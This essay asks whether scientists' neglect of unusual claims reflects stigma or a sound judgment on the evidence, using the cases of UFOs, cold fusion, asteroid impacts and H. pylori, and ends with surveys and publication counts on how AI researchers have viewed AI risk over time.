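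This supports the claim that there is a stigma, but the findings of people exempt from it give less support to the claim that there is anything to discover. Air forces have a strong motive to identify objects in their airspace, and an analyst with a security clearance can study a radar track without the press finding out. France has released files on some 1,600 UFO reports. Investigators could not explain about a quarter of the cases they examined, but they have not shown that any involved aliens.

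Wendt and Duvall would answer that air forces and the French were examining individual reports and never searched systematically. That's a fair point about method, but it's a different explanation from the one about careers. Hiring committees may deter astronomers from studying UFOs, but that can't explain why colonels, wealthy hobbyists and a French government office have failed to produce a convincing case. The more kinds of people whose failure needs excusing, the less likely it is that a single incentive explains them all.

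### What happens when the rewards change?

If a taboo explains neglect, lifting it should bring researchers in. The US government has partly lifted the taboo on UFOs. The Pentagon set up the All-domain Anomaly Resolution Office (AARO) in 2022, on orders from Congress, to investigate what officials now call unidentified anomalous phenomena, or UAP. NASA, once disinclined to take the subject seriously, convened its own study team, according to Scientific American's *It’s Time to Hear from Social Scientists about UFOs*. The Pentagon began publishing its UFO files in May 2026 and released a sixth batch in September, according to CBS News' *Pentagon releases more UFO files, including documents on secretive military program* (2026). That month, David (2026) reported in *The US government is 'sincere in its efforts to understand UAP'* that a new UAP Science Advisory Council had met at the Office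 of the Director of National Intelligence.

Researchers did take up the subject, including two scientists on the council who have studied the released videos. So the rewards caused at least some of the earlier neglect. The same events count against the political theory. Wendt and Duvall wrote that the authorities "cannot ask the question," but 14 years later the most powerful state in the world created an office to ask it. They could call the office another show trial, but then it is hard to say what a government would have to do to prove them wrong.

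The change in rewards did not produce aliens. A Pentagon review of decades of sightings found no evidence of them, as the Associated Press reported in Tucker (2024), *Pentagon report*. The most detailed recent figures are in AARO's *Fiscal Year 2025 Consolidated Annual Report on Unidentified Anomalous Phenomena*, which the Pentagon released in July 2026. The office received 319 new reports in the year to May 2025 and dealt with them as follows:

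| Outcome | Reports |
|---|---|
| Traced to balloons, birds, satellites, aircraft and other ordinary objects | 114 |
| Awaiting closure as satellites reflecting sunlight | 3 |
| Sent to specialists for further analysis | 9 |
| Archived because the data were insufficient | 191 |

The other two are probably duplicates, since the office merged two pairs of files. It also resolved 256 older cases, for a total of 370. Every one had an ordinary cause, which in one case was a person wearing a jet pack.

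Analysts close a case when they recognize the object, so a real alien craft would probably be among the cases they couldn't close. The 370 therefore shouldn't be treated as a random sample in which no aliens turned up. The number of cases that stay strange when there is enough information to judge them is more revealing. Of the 126 new reports, 117 (about 93 percent) had ordinary causes and 9 remain open. The archived reports, 60 percent of the total, are not evidence for either side. Brown (2026) points out in *The Pentagon has now released five batches of UAP files* that a case can count as unresolved simply because the records are too poor to support any answer.

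The share of inexplicable cases therefore looks smaller than the 25 to 30 percent Wendt and Duvall had in mind, although the figures come from different collections and one of the 9 could still turn out to be extraordinary. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon investigating mysterious UAP event reported by the Navy near Virginia’s coast* (2026) describes another case the office is investigating, a Navy report of about 100 objects in the air off the coast of Virginia. AARO says some accounts suggest performance beyond any known technology, but no technical data came with them.

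The remaining evidence is mostly testimony. Wendt and Duvall give extra weight to pilots, astronomers and other expert witnesses. Sean Kirkpatrick, who used to run the Pentagon's UFO office, disagrees. In October 2026 he said that a sighting of a triangular object by FBI personnel lacked evidence of anything extraterrestrial. *Former Pentagon UFO chief disputes FBI black triangle sighting* (Wehner, 2026) quotes him as calling the appeal to the witnesses' credibility a "classic authority bias."

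### How much would it cost to check?

Incentives are a better explanation for the neglect of a question when studying it takes a lot of time or money. A dowser who says he can find water with a stick can test himself in an afternoon with ten covered buckets, one of them full, and a friend who doesn't know which. If he blames the universities for the lack of evidence, it is reasonable to ask why he hasn't run the test himself.

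Some UFO reports are cheap to check. AARO acquired software that models satellites in three dimensions, and with it analysts identified 238 reported UFOs as sunlight flashing off satellites. Others are impossible to check at any price, because nobody recorded what the analyst needs. The two scientists on the advisory council, Jacob Haqq-Misra and Ravi Kopparapu, ran into this when they examined 112 videos that the Pentagon had released, as Hanks (2026), in *Scientists Just Analyzed More Than 100 UAP Videos*, reports. A video shows how fast an object crosses the picture. To get its real speed, an analyst also has to know how far away it was. For an object moving straight across the view of a stationary camera,

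speed = distance × angle covered per second (in radians)

If an object crossing 5 degrees of a camera's view each second is 100 meters away, it is moving at about 9 meters per second, an ordinary speed for a bird. If it is 10 kilometers away, it is moving at about 870 meters per second, more than twice the speed of sound. Both would look the same on the screen. Haqq-Misra told Hanks that most of the useful quantities in the released videos are redacted, and Kopparapu thought distance was perhaps the most important thing missing. More scientists with more funding and no fear of ridicule could watch the same videos for years and learn very little.

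The research that Wendt and Duvall want would require new instruments and a long-term commitment, which only governments and large institutions have been able to afford. That makes it easier to believe that incentives, and not just a low opinion of the subject, kept academics from doing it. But the research may still not be worth doing. Suppose a network of cameras and radars would cost $100 million, and proof of alien visitors would be worth $1 trillion to mankind. The network is a good investment if it has better than a 1 in 10,000 chance of providing the proof. That chance is the probability that aliens are here multiplied by the probability that the network would detect them if they were. If the visitors can hide as well as Wendt and Duvall suggest, the network would almost certainly miss them, and the money would be wasted even if aliens were likely to be here.

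## Neglected claims that were later examined

Nobody has yet done the systematic research on UFOs that Wendt and Duvall want, so it is hard to say whether the scientists who avoided the subject missed anything. Researchers did eventually examine some other shunned or ignored claims. Three of the best known are that nuclear fusion can happen in a jar at room temperature, that asteroids seriously endanger civilization, and that bacteria cause stomach ulcers. Supporters of all three have blamed the lack of interest on something other than the evidence. There is now enough evidence to check both their explanations for the neglect and the claims themselves.

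### Cold fusion was tested first and shunned afterward

On March 23, 1989, the electrochemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced at a University of Utah press conference that they had produced nuclear fusion on a tabletop. They had run a current through heavy water, which contains deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, so that deuterium collected inside a palladium electrode. They said the cell gave off more heat than any chemical reaction could explain. Fusion normally needs temperatures of many millions of degrees because nuclei repel one another so strongly. If the claim were true, fusion could become a source of cheap, clean energy.

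Laboratories around the world tried the cold fusion experiment within weeks of the press conference, and most found nothing. On May 1, researchers from Caltech attacked the claim at a meeting of the American Physical Society, and their colleague David Goodstein later wrote that this ended cold fusion's place in mainstream science. Messinger, Metzler and Price (2026), in *Gatekeeping*, a history openly sympathetic to cold fusion, think serious attention lasted some months longer. In November a panel of the US Department of Energy reported no convincing evidence of a useful energy source. It advised against special funding but favored modest support for careful experiments. A year after the press conference, David Lindley, an associate editor at *Nature*, wondered in print whether "unrestrained mockery" would have finished cold fusion off sooner.

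Scientists began to neglect cold fusion only after experiments had failed to find it and the field had rejected it. AI risk had no such history. Nobody had run experiments to look for the danger by 1995, so a computer scientist who avoided the subject then was not reacting to negative results. People who compare the two often overlook this difference.

How much the failed tests of 1989 proved depends on how likely they were to detect the effect. Messinger and colleagues point out that Fleischmann and Pons had published only a partial description of their method, so most laboratories had to improvise. They also cite Peter Hagelstein of MIT, who reports that Fleischmann and Pons claimed to get excess heat from only 10 to 20 percent of their electrodes, while a celebrated failed test at MIT used just one. If the true figure was 15 percent, a single electrode would show nothing 85 percent of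 the time even if the effect was real. The likelihood ratio against cold fusion from one such failure is

1 / 0.85 ≈ 1.2

which is hardly any evidence. If a laboratory tries 20 electrodes and none of them works, the ratio is

1 / 0.85²⁰ ≈ 26

Twenty laboratories with one electrode each would supply the same evidence if their chances of success were independent, but they may not have been. By 1993, American and Japanese groups were reporting that the heat appeared only when the palladium held at least 0.85 deuterium atoms per palladium atom, which is very hard to achieve. If they were right, and every laboratory in 1989 fell short of that level, even 100 failures would not be evidence against the effect.

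An effect that appears only under conditions nobody can specify is also easy to defend. The physicist Norman Ramsey, who co-chaired the Energy Department's cold fusion panel, threatened to resign unless it added a preamble he had drafted to soften the report. In it, he noted that believers can discount any good experiment that finds nothing by saying it failed for unknown reasons. Ramsey meant this as a reason not to call the matter closed, but it also helps explain why critics lost patience.

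### The reputation trap

After 1990 few respectable physicists would associate themselves with cold fusion. Huw Price, who co-wrote *Gatekeeping*, considers it the clearest example of a reputation trap. In *Risk and Scientific Reputation*, Price (2022) says that outsiders stay away for fear that any association will damage their reputations, while insiders are already too disreputable for anyone to listen to their arguments. He thinks the reasoning that sustains the trap is circular. People ignore new positive results because they consider cold fusion pseudoscience, and they consider it pseudoscience because the tests failed in 1989.

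There is good evidence for the cold fusion trap apart from the neglect itself, so it meets the most basic of the five tests for an incentive explanation. Carl Gotzmer, the chief scientist of a US Navy laboratory, said others who had tried the research considered it "a career ender." Julian Schwinger, a Nobel laureate in physics, sent a leading journal a paper on how cold fusion might work, and resigned from the American Physical Society over the reviewers' contempt. In 2009 the television program *60 Minutes* asked Rob Duncan, an expert on measuring energy who thought critics had debunked cold fusion long ago, to inspect a laboratory in Israel. He came back convinced that the excess heat was real. A prominent professor then telephoned him in a rage and, by Duncan's account, refused to go through the data with him.

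Stigma can also make the evidence less reliable. Goodstein, who had friends on both sides of the cold fusion dispute, observed in 1994 that cold fusion researchers seldom criticized one another because they felt besieged and did not want to give their opponents anything to use against them. As a result, cranks flourished. An outsider would have seen a lot of bad work and could not easily have told whether the subject or the researchers' isolation was to blame.

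The trap is directly connected to AI risk. In the spring of 2012, Price was discussing plans for the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge with the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Price remarked that some of the issues they wanted it to study had a poor reputation and seemed "a bit flakey." Rees agreed and said this was why the project mattered, since serious risks might be neglected because of their reputation. They decided that the centre could use Cambridge's name, and those of the centre's distinguished supporters, to offset this. In 2017 it held a workshop where researchers described the reputational trouble they had run into over subjects including AI risk, geoengineering, nanotechnology and cold fusion.

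Price says the founders wanted to find out which disreputable risks needed attention and which could safely remain neglected. They did not assume that every such risk was real. Their incentive explanation gave them a reason to examine neglected claims, and cold fusion is a fair test of how such an examination can turn out.

### What people found when they looked again

The Department of Energy reviewed cold fusion a second time in 2004, at the request of researchers in the field. Six of its 18 reviewers were at least somewhat convinced that nuclear reactions were happening at low energies, one of them completely. Michael McKubre, a leading cold fusion researcher, said the nine reviewers who also attended a one-day meeting were almost uniformly positive. Since only six reviewers were even somewhat convinced about nuclear reactions, some of the nine must have been positive about something weaker,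 perhaps the quality of the work.

Nearly all the reviewers agreed that funding agencies should consider well-designed proposals, though researchers complained that money remained as scarce as before. People who examined the evidence were evidently less hostile than the subject's reputation would suggest, but after 15 years of work by believers, 12 of the 18 reviewers were not even somewhat convinced.

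Google spent about $10 million on a more thorough search, which involved some 12 projects and roughly 30 researchers and stayed confidential until *Nature* published a report on it in 2019. The team, led by the chemist Curtis Berlinguette of the University of British Columbia, had found no evidence of the excess heat that Fleischmann and Pons described. Believers in cold fusion cannot easily blame this result on prejudice, because Berlinguette said it had seemed irresponsible not to take another look.

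The search had a weakness. Berlinguette's team said it had not managed to create the conditions that believers think necessary, and concluded that continued skepticism was justified but that nobody could yet rule the phenomenon out. Messinger and colleagues go further, objecting that the team could not have replicated the original experiments because nobody recorded them in enough detail. McKubre knew of only one attempt to copy the 1989 apparatus exactly, by a team of engineers in the 1990s who reported success.

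The objection is fair, but it is also a problem for supporters. If after 30 years they still cannot write down a procedure that reliably produces the effect, outsiders cannot test it properly, and supporters cannot be sure they are all seeing the same thing.

Google's interest made the subject safer for others to take up. The European Union gave two teams a total of about €9.7 million and mentioned Google's experiments in its description of one project. Gotzmer's laboratory organized a joint investigation by several government laboratories and credited the *Nature* paper with prompting it. ARPA-E, the Energy Department's agency for high-risk research, then put about $10 million into eight projects. This is what one would expect if stigma had been keeping researchers out until a respected organization took up the subject.

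### Price's bets

In 2015 Price published an article about the reputation trap, and critics replied that cold fusion was too improbable to deserve attention. Several of them made bets with him at long odds. Price would win if, after three years, at least one of two inventors had produced fairly convincing evidence (a probability above 50 percent) that his device generated substantial excess heat. If the two sides could not agree, three judges would decide. The money would go to research on existential risk.

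One of the inventors, the Italian engineer Andrea Rossi, seemed to be doing well in 2015. Physicists had tested his device and reported large amounts of heat, and he had an American patent and a wealthy backer. The backer later refused to pay him an $89 million fee, Rossi sued, and they settled out of court. By 2019 Price conceded there was evidence of dishonesty. Price remained confident about the other inventor, Robert Godes of Brillouin Energy, because an experienced tester at the laboratory SRI International had confirmed several watts of excess heat. In March 2019 he wrote that Brillouin was much more likely than not to have what it claimed.

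The three judges, all physicists, ruled against him on both inventors a few months later. He says they were more open to his view that the subject deserved serious attention.

Price's lost bets suggest that someone who understands how stigma distorts opinion can correct for it too much, though they don't show that he was wrong about the trap, because they were about particular devices. In his 2022 chapter, he gave a probability of at least 80 percent to the Japanese company Clean Planet's claim that its devices produced large amounts of heat by a nuclear process. A Japanese business site had reported that the company would build a prototype boiler in 2022 and sell the product from 2023. In January 2026, Price and his co-authors still described a working prototype as something that Clean Planet or a rival might release in the future.

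Price asked his critics what they could know that all the scientists reporting positive results did not. One answer is that they knew how those scientists had been selected. If working on a subject damages people's reputations, those who stay in it will mostly be people who already believe in it, so agreement among even a hundred of them is weaker evidence than it looks.

### Did the critics throw out real science?

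Messinger and colleagues are nearly certain that the critics of 1989 were reckless, given how much the world stood to lose if it wrongly dismissed a new source of energy. They think it highly probable that the critics discarded some interesting science. They claim only a "significant probability, difficult to assess accurately" that the critics discarded an important technology, which is the charge that matters most to the public.

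Two of the three, Jonah Messinger and Florian Metzler, belong to a team in ARPA-E's program. They also received some support from the Anthropocene Institute, whose president has invested in Brillouin. They openly say they are participants in the field and call their history both incomplete and biased. Anyone who discounts the critics' verdict because they had reputations to protect should also discount this history's verdict a little.

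New experiments provide some evidence about the charge of discarded science. In August 2025, Berlinguette's group reported in *Nature* that forcing deuterium into a palladium target by electrochemistry raised the fusion rate by an average of 15 percent. According to Nature Asia, the device produces about a billionth of a watt for every 15 watts it takes in. Ball, in *Has the case for fusion gone cold*, explains that the device is a miniature particle accelerator, which fires deuterium ions into the target fast enough that some fuse even without the added deuterium. The extra deuterium gives the beam more to hit. Fleischmann and Pons had no beam, and Ball does not think the result vindicates them.

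*Enhanced nuclear fusion in the sub-keV energy regime* (Karahadian, Colborne and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of bombarding deuterium-loaded palladium and titanium foils with ions at energies from 6.5 down to 0.25 kiloelectronvolts (keV). Fusion should become exponentially rarer as the energy drops, but the reported rate stopped falling below about 2.5 keV. At the lowest energy, it was more than a billion billion times what theory predicts for bare nuclei. Physicists already knew that electrons in a metal partly shield nuclei from each other's charge, but the rate at the lowest energies was still nearly a billion times what this shielding would produce.

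Karahadian and colleagues counted the protons and neutrons that fusion gives off, which are harder to mistake for something else than a little extra heat is. The study appeared in *Nature Communications* in July 2026, according to Berkeley Lab's *When it comes to fusion, materials matter* (2026).

The factor of a billion billion is so large mainly because the predicted rate is so small. By the standard formula for quantum tunneling, bare nuclei should fuse something like 10,000 billion billion times less often at 0.25 keV than at 6.5 keV. Even after the increase, fusion at the lower energy is still thousands of times rarer, and Karahadian and colleagues say the rates are many orders of magnitude too low to supply energy. When they turned off the beam and kept loading the foils by electrochemistry, roughly as Fleischmann and Pons did, the proton signal fell to background.

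Incentives largely explain why physicists neglected cold fusion after 1990. Stigma kept them away from a subject that contained something worth studying, and they returned when it gained funding and respectability. They found an unusual effect in metals under bombardment, but no one has reliably demonstrated tabletop fusion that produces useful heat, which is what the field's ostracized defenders had claimed.

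### Asteroid impacts

By the 1940s astronomers knew of several asteroids that cross the Earth's orbit, and could work out that some must hit the Earth over millions of years. Hardly anyone treated this as a practical problem. Geologists distrusted explanations that relied on sudden catastrophes because they recalled Noah's flood. Astronomers mostly built careers on stars and galaxies, and some called asteroids "the vermin of the skies" because their trails spoiled photographs. To find dangerous asteroids, astronomers had to compare photographic plates by eye, night after night.

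In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez, his geologist son Walter, and two colleagues reported unusual amounts of iridium in rock from the time the dinosaurs died out. Iridium is rare in the Earth's crust and more common in asteroids, and they argued that an asteroid about 10 kilometers across had caused the extinction. Other scientists immediately took up the idea, either to support it or to attack it. It also met with ridicule. The *New York Times* wrote in a 1985 editorial that astronomers should let astrologers look for the causes of earthly events in the stars. Researchers who wanted to search for the next asteroid that might hit Earth complained of a "giggle factor" among officials and colleagues.

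Several of the scientists who kept studying asteroid impacts had little to fear from ridicule. Luis Alvarez had a Nobel Prize, and Eugene Shoemaker, who had started a photographic search with Eleanor Helin in 1973, was one of the most eminent planetary geologists. NASA sponsored a workshop on the danger of impacts in 1981 but never published the report. Even in the early 1990s, the astronomer David Morrison used to say that fewer people were searching for dangerous asteroids than worked in a single McDonald's.

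In March 1989 an asteroid a few hundred meters across passed within about 700,000 kilometers of Earth, less than twice the distance to the Moon, and astronomers noticed it only afterward. Congress told NASA to study the problem. In 1992 a committee led by Morrison proposed the Spaceguard Survey, a network of telescopes to find nearly all large asteroids that could hit Earth.

Clark Chapman and Morrison published the best-known estimate of the risk in *Nature* in January 1994. They put the chance that an object about 2 kilometers across would hit during the next century, and kill a large fraction of humanity, at 1 in 10,000. They estimated an American's lifetime chance of dying in an impact at about 1 in 20,000, similar to the chance of dying in a plane crash. This sounds absurd, since nobody knows anyone whom an asteroid has killed, but the arithmetic is simple. If an impact that kills a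 quarter of humanity happens once every 500,000 years, each person's yearly risk is

0.25 / 500,000 = 1 in 2 million

which comes to about 1 in 27,000 over 75 years.

That July, fragments of a comet struck Jupiter while astronomers around the world watched, and some left dark marks as wide as the Earth. In 1998 NASA set out to find 90 percent of the near-Earth asteroids larger than 1 kilometer within ten years. It reached 90 percent around 2011. None of the large asteroids in the catalog is on course to hit the Earth in the next century.

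The alarming answer was false for those asteroids, but the question was still worth asking because nobody could have known that without looking. If the undiscovered asteroids are no more dangerous than the ones already found were, the surveys have cut the risk of an unexpected collision with a large asteroid by more than 90%.

Incentives explain only part of the neglect here. The ridicule was real, but a nearly complete asteroid survey would also have taken an enormous amount of labor before electronic detectors and cheap computers became available in the 1980s and 1990s. Better equipment, a near miss, a collision on Jupiter and government money all came within about ten years, so it is hard to say how much each contributed to ending the neglect. Unlike people worried about AI, Chapman and Morrison could also estimate the danger from craters and asteroid counts, without waiting for a disaster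 or relying on a speculative story about one.

### *Helicobacter pylori*

Price mentions Barry Marshall and Robin Warren several times as mavericks who were proved right. In the usual version of their story, doctors believed that stress and acid caused ulcers and laughed at two Australians who blamed a bacterium. Drug companies did not want a cure because they were earning large profits from acid-blocking pills that patients had to keep taking. Marshall had to drink the bacteria himself before anyone took the idea seriously, and years later he and Warren won the Nobel Prize.

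Much of this happened, but the claim was less neglected than the story implies. Warren, a pathologist in Perth, noticed curved bacteria in stomach samples in 1979. Marshall, a young doctor in training, joined him in 1981, and in 1982 they grew the bacteria, now called *Helicobacter pylori*. *The Lancet*, a leading medical journal, printed letters from both of them in 1983 and their full paper in 1984. Other laboratories soon confirmed that people with ulcers usually had the bacteria.

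Doctors still had good reason to doubt that the bacteria caused the ulcers, since the bacteria might simply have thrived in stomachs that were already damaged. Marshall drank a culture of the bacteria in 1984, but he developed an inflamed stomach and no ulcer, so this did not settle the question. A 1988 trial by Marshall and his colleagues was much better evidence. Ulcers came back within a year in 84 percent of patients who still had the bacteria, and in only 21 percent of those cleared of them. In 1994 an expert panel of the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics for infected ulcer patients.

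Official advice came 11 years after the first letters, with the decisive trials somewhere in the middle. The physician Kimball Atwood reviewed this history in *Skeptical Inquirer* in 2004 and concluded that the ostracism was mostly a myth. Some specialists were dismissive, and many were slow to change what they prescribed. But commercial interests lay on both sides. Bismuth, an old stomach remedy, acts against the bacteria, so companies that sold it had a reason to support Marshall's work.

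The years before 1979 are a better example of neglect. Pathologists had occasionally reported spiral bacteria in human stomachs since the nineteenth century. In 1954 the American doctor Eddy Palmer examined more than 1,000 stomach samples and found none, and interest faded. He had used a stain that shows the bacteria poorly, but his result looked conclusive because doctors already believed that nothing could live in so much acid. This neglect can be explained without appealing to careers or funding.

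The Greek doctor John Lykoudis fits the image of the shunned outsider much better than Marshall does. He began treating ulcer patients with antibiotics in 1958, but he could not get his results published in a leading American journal, and a disciplinary committee fined him. He died in 1980, before research supported treating ulcers with antibiotics. He had never run a controlled trial, so his colleagues had no good way to distinguish him from the many other doctors selling their own remedies.

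### Why famous vindications mislead

In 1983 Marshall submitted a paper to the annual meeting of the Gastroenterological Society of Australia. The society accepted 56 of the 67 submissions, and his was one of the 11 it rejected. People still tell the story of that rejection, but hardly anybody asks about the other ten papers, which are just as relevant to whether the society's rejections were a good guide.

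Lists of vindicated outsiders have this problem throughout. Take the earlier example of 1,000 neglected claims, of which 10 are true, and suppose people remember 8 of the true ones and 16 of the 990 false ones. Someone who studies the remembered cases will find that 8 out of 24, or 33 percent, came true, when the real figure is 1 percent. In odds, the rule is

remembered odds = real odds × (chance of remembering a true claim / chance of remembering a false one)

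In this example, a true claim is about 50 times as likely to be remembered as a false one, which turns odds of 1 to 99 into odds of 1 to 2. Price and his colleagues acknowledged this problem in their grant application to study reputation in science, where they wrote that far more fringe proposals have failed historically than have been vindicated.

Scientists whose claims were eventually accepted may remember more resistance than they met, and writers like stories about underdogs. As a result, claims that experts doubted for a few years and then accepted, such as the claim that *H. pylori* causes ulcers, end up on lists of claims that experts refused to consider. Anyone who uses such a list to show that neglected ideas often prove true is counting some ideas that were not neglected.

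A list of vindicated claims can also understate how often neglected claims are true, because it omits true claims that nobody has examined. If Warren had been less observant, Lykoudis might still be considered a crank. Failures such as cold fusion are also easy to remember, which can make neglected claims seem wrong more often than they are. But researchers are more likely to examine neglected claims that look promising, so the claims they examine are probably true more often than the rest.

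Three famous cases cannot establish a base rate. Even if they had been picked at random and two had turned out well, a person with no prior opinion should conclude only that the success rate is probably between about 19 and 93 percent. The number of successes also depends on the standard used. All three cases succeeded if research only had to turn up something worth knowing, but cold fusion has failed so far if its original supporters had to be right about the main point. The looser standard fits the argument from neglect better, because that argument concerns whether a question deserves study, but it is also much easier to meet.

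A usable base rate would have to come from a list that somebody drew up before knowing the results. A historian could follow all 11 papers that the Australian society rejected, or every proposal that a funding agency turned down in 1985. For dangers, she could take every hazard in a 1975 book on future technology and count how many later proved worth studying. She would still have to decide which of them experts had really neglected, and the history of *H. pylori* shows how easily people get that wrong.

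## Why academics neglected AI risk and what changed

People have polled AI researchers about advanced AI on and off since 1972, so there is less need than usual to guess what scientists thought about a question they didn't study. The answers help show whether researchers neglected AI risk because they thought it unimportant.

### Early warnings and the first university centers

In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in the journal *Science* that people who build a machine they can't easily interrupt had better be sure they have given it the purpose they really want. Five years later the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes, described an "intelligence explosion," in which a machine cleverer than any person could design a still cleverer one, which could do the same, and people would soon be far behind. Good thought the first such machine would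 be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He found it curious that so few people outside science fiction made this point.

Few academics argued that AI was a risk during the rest of the twentieth century. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, traces the modern study of alignment, which tries to make AI act in accordance with human values, to Yudkowsky. He had no academic post when he founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published a thought experiment in 2003 about an AI system whose only goal is to make paperclips, and founded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute two years later. Price, Rees and Tallinn launched their Cambridge center in 2012. In 2016 Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook,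 founded the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at Berkeley, the first of these centers led by a computer scientist.

AI researchers did once discuss the danger as a profession. In 2008 Eric Horvitz, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), convened a panel of leading researchers on the long-term future of AI. The panel met at Asilomar in California in February 2009. According to its interim report that August, the panel was skeptical overall about an intelligence explosion and about people losing control of intelligent systems on a large scale. But its members agreed that more research on understanding and verifying the behavior of complex systems would be valuable.

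This is the closest thing to a rejection in the early history of the subject. A defender of the argument from neglect can fairly say that senior people heard the alarming claim and doubted it. But the panel ran no experiments, and its interim report mostly summarized opinions. Its members doubted that the disaster would happen, but they could still have thought the question deserved study, since by Jones's figures even a 1 percent risk is valuable to remove.

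Experts were no longer silent about AI risk by May 2023, when hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) names Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio among those who argue that intelligent machines could endanger civilization. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with both of them, thinks the probability of this is effectively zero.

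### Papers and money

Research papers lagged behind the statements. DailyAI's *Just 2% of AI research is looking at safety* (2024) reports that roughly 2 percent of AI papers from 2017 to 2022 dealt with safety, according to a Georgetown University count. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* says the Georgetown researchers' definition of safety went beyond existential risk, so research on catastrophic risk must have been rarer still.

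A later count, *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025), found a much higher share. Of 9,439 papers on generative AI, 1,178, or about 12 percent, were on safety and reliability. The papers came from six American universities and five companies between January 2020 and March 2025, and the universities accounted for 795 of the 1,178. These figures don't show that the share rose sixfold, because the later count covered only generative AI research at leading institutions and included work on bias and other faults of everyday products.

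*How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a post on LessWrong, is a better guide to growth because it applies the same method across several years. It counts 9 safety papers in 2019 and 954 in 2026. Machine learning as a whole also grew, but by far less than a hundredfold.

The field also attracted money and students. Transformer reports that by late 2025 the foundation Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy, and Transformer's main funder) had given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on powerful AI. Applications to MATS, a program that trains newcomers to the field, had risen about twentyfold in three years.

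### What researchers said when pollsters asked

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports the results of a questionnaire sent to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. Müller and Bostrom explained that some people were worried about advanced AI while others ignored the issue or considered it science fiction, and they wanted to know how opinion divided. About 170 people answered. On average, respondents gave a chance of about one in three that the arrival of machines far more intelligent than people would turn out badly or extremely badly. But two of the four groups had attended conferences on the theory of AI or on human-level AI, so they were unusually interested in the subject.

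*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 survey with a better sample. It contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015. The research group AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023 with nearly the same questions, and in 2023 added researchers who had published at four more venues (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). The last column of the table gives the year by which respondents, taken together, saw an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people.

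| Survey | Responses | Response rate | Median chance of an extremely bad outcome | Even chance of machines that outdo people at every task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 5% | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 5% | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% | 2047 |

The questionnaire gave human extinction as its example of an extremely bad outcome. In 2023 respondents also answered one of three questions more directly about extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment." The medians were 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published a peer-reviewed account of the 2022 and 2023 surveys in October 2025.

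Most researchers did not reply to the survey, and those worried about AI may have been more likely to. Grace responds in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitation did not mention risk, respondents received $50, and about 95 percent of those who started the survey finished it. She looked at respondents who had thought little or very little about the social impact of machines smarter than humans. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment was also 5 percent. This makes it unlikely that the result came from worried researchers replying more often.

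O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, got what looks like the opposite answer. In the summer of 2024 they invited 99,516 people who had published AI papers to take a survey. 5,318 completed it, and the analysis covered 4,260 of them. When asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", only 3 percent mentioned existential risk. Another 4 percent mentioned alignment and control, and just under 11 percent mentioned malicious use, the most common worry. O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking researchers for probabilities of extinction because they think this treats researchers as having special knowledge of the future and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk.

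The two results are compatible. A homeowner might worry most about damp and still think there is a 5 percent chance that her house will burn down one day, which would be reason enough to buy fire insurance. Similarly, the 3 percent figure shows that extinction was seldom researchers' main worry, which helps explain why few of them worked on it, but it does not show that the rest thought the risk negligible.

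AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024 and said in October 2025 that the results were still to come. The newest figures come from a panel that regularly answers forecasting questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the panel's estimates, made in May and June 2026, of the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100 that kills more than 10 percent of the world's population within five years. The median expert put that chance at 2 percent if AI progresses slowly up to 2030 and at 10 percent if it progresses rapidly. These figures can't be compared directly with the 5 percent in the earlier surveys, because the death of a tenth of humanity is much less extreme than extinction and each forecast assumes a particular speed of progress.

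### Was the neglect a verdict?

When asked, most researchers did not give AI risk a probability close to zero, as we would expect them to have done if they had neglected it because they had concluded it was negligible. The surveys show that some people working in AI were worried about extinction by 2016 at the latest. Grace says people have often assumed that nobody in the field is worried, and that the public would have good reason to feel reassured if this were true.

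But the 2016 survey also contains the best evidence for the other side. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues showed some respondents an excerpt from Russell, who argues that a highly capable machine will do exactly what people ask for, which may not be what they want. Seventy percent thought this was at least a moderately important problem. Yet 63 percent thought working on it now was less valuable than working on other problems in the field, and about 8 percent thought it more valuable.

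Many researchers, then, did have an opinion about priorities, which was roughly that work on AI risk could wait. They could agree that the problem would eventually need attention and still put more urgent work first. Waiting may have seemed sensible to those who expected human-level machines in the 2060s, especially if they had no idea how to start. Their view is evidence against the value of early work, but it is much weaker evidence that the danger was small.

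By 2023, 54 percent of researchers surveyed put the problem in one of the top two categories of importance, up from 39 percent in 2016, and 57 percent thought it was harder than other problems in AI. But they still did not generally think working on it was more valuable than working on other problems. This is some evidence against the view that researchers wanted to study AI risk and only career concerns stopped them.

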